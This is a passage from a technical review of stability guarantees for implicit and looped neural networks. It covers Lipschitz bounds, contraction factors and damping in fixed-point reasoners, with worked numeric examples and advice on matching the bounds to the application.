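Bear and colleagues call their Lipschitz constant approximate. They use the standard normalisation method, which flattens each convolution kernel into a matrix and divides by that matrix's norm. This norm can be smaller than the norm of the convolution. For example, a kernel with three weights of $1/\sqrt3$ has norm 1 when flattened, but it multiplies a long constant signal by $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. A guarantee of convergence would need the norm of the convolution.

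Training can push an update's contraction factor close to the maximum its design allows. *Countercurrent Multiplier Networks* (2026) describes an update that is a contraction by design. Its measured contraction factor $\mu$ rose from 0.882 to 0.982 during training. If $L_x$ stayed the same, the limit on the finished map's sensitivity, $L_x/(1-\mu)$, rose from $8.5L_x$ to $56L_x$. Someone who needs to limit the output's sensitivity should therefore set the maximum contraction factor well below 1.

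### Looped transformers and damping

Since standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, recent looped transformers mostly use weaker guarantees.

In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) multiply the old state by a factor $\alpha$ before adding the input. If the block of layers has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$ and $\alpha\lambda$ is below 1, the loop is a contraction. They start with a small $\alpha$ but let it change during training, because too much contraction would limit the functions the network can represent. The trained network therefore doesn't always satisfy the condition, and on some inputs its state circles around a fixed point without settling.

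They deal with this by damping, which moves the state only part of the way to the update's result:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,G(y, x)$$

*Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) explains that, near a fixed point, damping changes each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the update's Jacobian to $1 - \beta + \beta\lambda_i$. With $\beta = 0.5$, an eigenvalue of −1.2 becomes −0.1, so an oscillation that was growing dies out quickly. An eigenvalue of 1.2 becomes 1.1, and no amount of damping brings it below 1. Movahedi and colleagues prove that if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1, a small enough $\beta$ always makes the iteration converge near the fixed point.

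Damping doesn't move the fixed points, so it leaves their sensitivity to the input unchanged. In the formula $(I - J_y)^{-1}J_x$, damping multiplies both $I - J_y$ and $J_x$ by $\beta$, and the factors cancel. Damping is therefore a good first remedy for a loop that oscillates around a correct answer where the map is steep, but it doesn't help a loop that is too sensitive to its input.

The model of Movahedi and colleagues has 7 million parameters and solved 94.2% of a set of very hard sudokus. The Tiny Reasoning Model, an earlier looped network of the same size, reportedly solved 74.7%. On hard mazes, the scores were 87.0% and 85.3%, respectively. Stability didn't reduce accuracy on these tasks, although other changes to the architecture also contributed to the results. Movahedi and colleagues' model stops when the next update would barely change the state, or when damping has made the steps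 too small, so it can stop without reaching a fixed point.

Other designs guarantee that a fixed point exists without making the update a contraction. *Reasoning on the Simplex* cites Brouwer's theorem, which implies that any continuous update on a set such as the possible lists of probabilities has at least one fixed point. The theorem doesn't guarantee that repeating the update converges. For example, the update $p \leftarrow 1 - p$ on the numbers from 0 to 1 has the fixed point 0.5, but starting from 0.2 it alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. With damping of 0.5, it reaches 0.5 in one step. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves a similar existence result for states on a sphere. This result requires the input injection, because some continuous updates, such as rotating a circle, move every point. The paper also adds a form of damping that makes suitable fixed points attract nearby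 states.

*Solve the Loop* (2026) assumes contraction only within a ball that the update maps into itself. This is much weaker than assuming contraction everywhere, but the guarantee covers only runs that start in the ball.

*Parcae* (2026) limits the spectral norm of the injection parameters in looped language models to stop the state from growing out of control. The resulting models matched the quality of ordinary transformers up to twice their size. Even with the state under control, extra loops at test time gave steadily smaller gains.

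### The case against one limit for all inputs

Liu and colleagues object that a single global Lipschitz bound on the fixed point removes the main advantage of implicit models, which is that a simple update can produce a steep map.

Bounding a model's Lipschitz constant can limit its accuracy. For example, the function $1/x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 100 on inputs from 0.1 to 1. Suppose a model of this function has a constant of at most 10. Between $x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.316$, the correct output falls from 10 to 3.16, a change of 6.84, but the model's output can change by at most 2.16. The model must therefore be wrong by at least 2.3 at one of these two inputs, regardless of its size or training time.

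A uniform contraction factor has the same effect if the update's sensitivity to the input is also bounded. If $\mu$ is at most 0.9 for every input and $L_x$ is at most 1, the finished map's Lipschitz constant can't exceed 10. Regular updates avoid this limit because their contraction factor can vary with the input, as it does for the reciprocal.

However, contraction alone doesn't rule out steep targets. The update $y/2 + F(x)/2$ has a contraction factor of 0.5 for any target $F$, because all the steepness is in the input's path. Sato and Iiduka, and Bear and colleagues, don't limit that path, so the objection applies less to their designs than to those of Revay and colleagues, who limit the whole map. In the designs that don't limit the input's path, a uniform contraction factor still prevents steepness from building up through iteration. The steepness has to come from the input's path instead,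 which may require a larger network.

Guarantees also tend to exclude networks that would have worked. Buehlmaier tested a small loop with eight numbers in its state and a tanh activation. The contraction condition guaranteed convergence only when the feedback strength was below 0.117, but the loop still converged at 0.25 and did not fail until 0.30. The condition assumes that every tanh has its maximum slope of 1, but the slopes at the actual fixed point were lower.

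Liu and colleagues recommend building knowledge of the problem into the update instead of imposing a uniform limit. Their deblurring models derive from an optimisation problem that balances two aims: the restored image should match the photograph when blurred again, and it should be close to the set of plausible images.

A single wave pattern shows how such knowledge can limit sensitivity without a blanket rule. In the earlier deblurring example, with a typical wave strength of 1 and noise of 0.2, let the blur multiply the wave's strength by $s$, and add a pull towards zero to the update:

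$$y \leftarrow y + s\,(x - sy) - 0.04\,y$$

The number 0.04 is the square of the noise level relative to the wave. The fixed point is $x$ multiplied by $s/(s^2 + 0.04)$, the gain with the lowest mean squared error. This gain is 1.06 for a wave that the blur barely weakens ($s = 0.9$), 2.5 for $s = 0.2$, and 0.5 for $s = 0.02$, where the photograph contains almost nothing but noise. No value of $s$ gives a gain above 2.5, so the pull towards plausible images also guarantees a limit on the gain.

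The guarantee is this simple only because the update is linear. In the models that Liu and colleagues trained, a neural network replaces the pull towards zero, and ordinary training doesn't bound its response. They say that problem knowledge leads to robustness as well as accuracy, but their experiments didn't search for the worst perturbation, so the evidence supports their advice much better for accuracy than for security.

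### Matching the limit to the use

A guarantee can be worth some lost accuracy when inputs may be attacked. In the digit experiments by Revay and colleagues, the error rate of the model with a bound of 1 is 0.32 percentage points higher than the monotone model's on clean images and 36.4 points lower under attacks of length up to 5. By a rough calculation, if all errors are equally bad, the bounded model is better once about 0.9% of inputs are attacked. Tightening the bound from 1 to 0.2 raises the error rate by another 5.05 points on clean images and lowers it by only 5.0 under the same attacks, so it helps only if more than half of all inputs are attacked.

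The calculation depends on one weak attack, and it leaves out the value of the proof. A spam filter's operator can measure losses and retrain, but someone who must show in advance that a sensor error can't move a control signal too far needs a bound on the whole map, even if the bounded network is somewhat less accurate. The limit on the Lipschitz constant should come from the application. For example, if the sensor can be off by 0.1 and the signal may move by at most 0.5, the constant has to be 5 or less.

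If the inputs are trustworthy and the problem is speed or instability, limiting the whole map needlessly reduces accuracy. Damping is worth trying first because it leaves the answers unchanged. If the loop still doesn't settle, or takes too long, limiting the state response helps. This limit can be strict for image classification, as Sato and Iiduka found, but should be close to 1 for mazes and other problems where information has to travel far.

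For scientific computing and optimisation, where the correct map is often known to be steep, the advice of Liu and colleagues is usually the better choice. If the steep region is still too dangerous to use, one can restrict the inputs without changing the network. A program that computes $1/x$ could reject any $x$ below 0.1, which caps the sensitivity with no loss of accuracy on the inputs it accepts.
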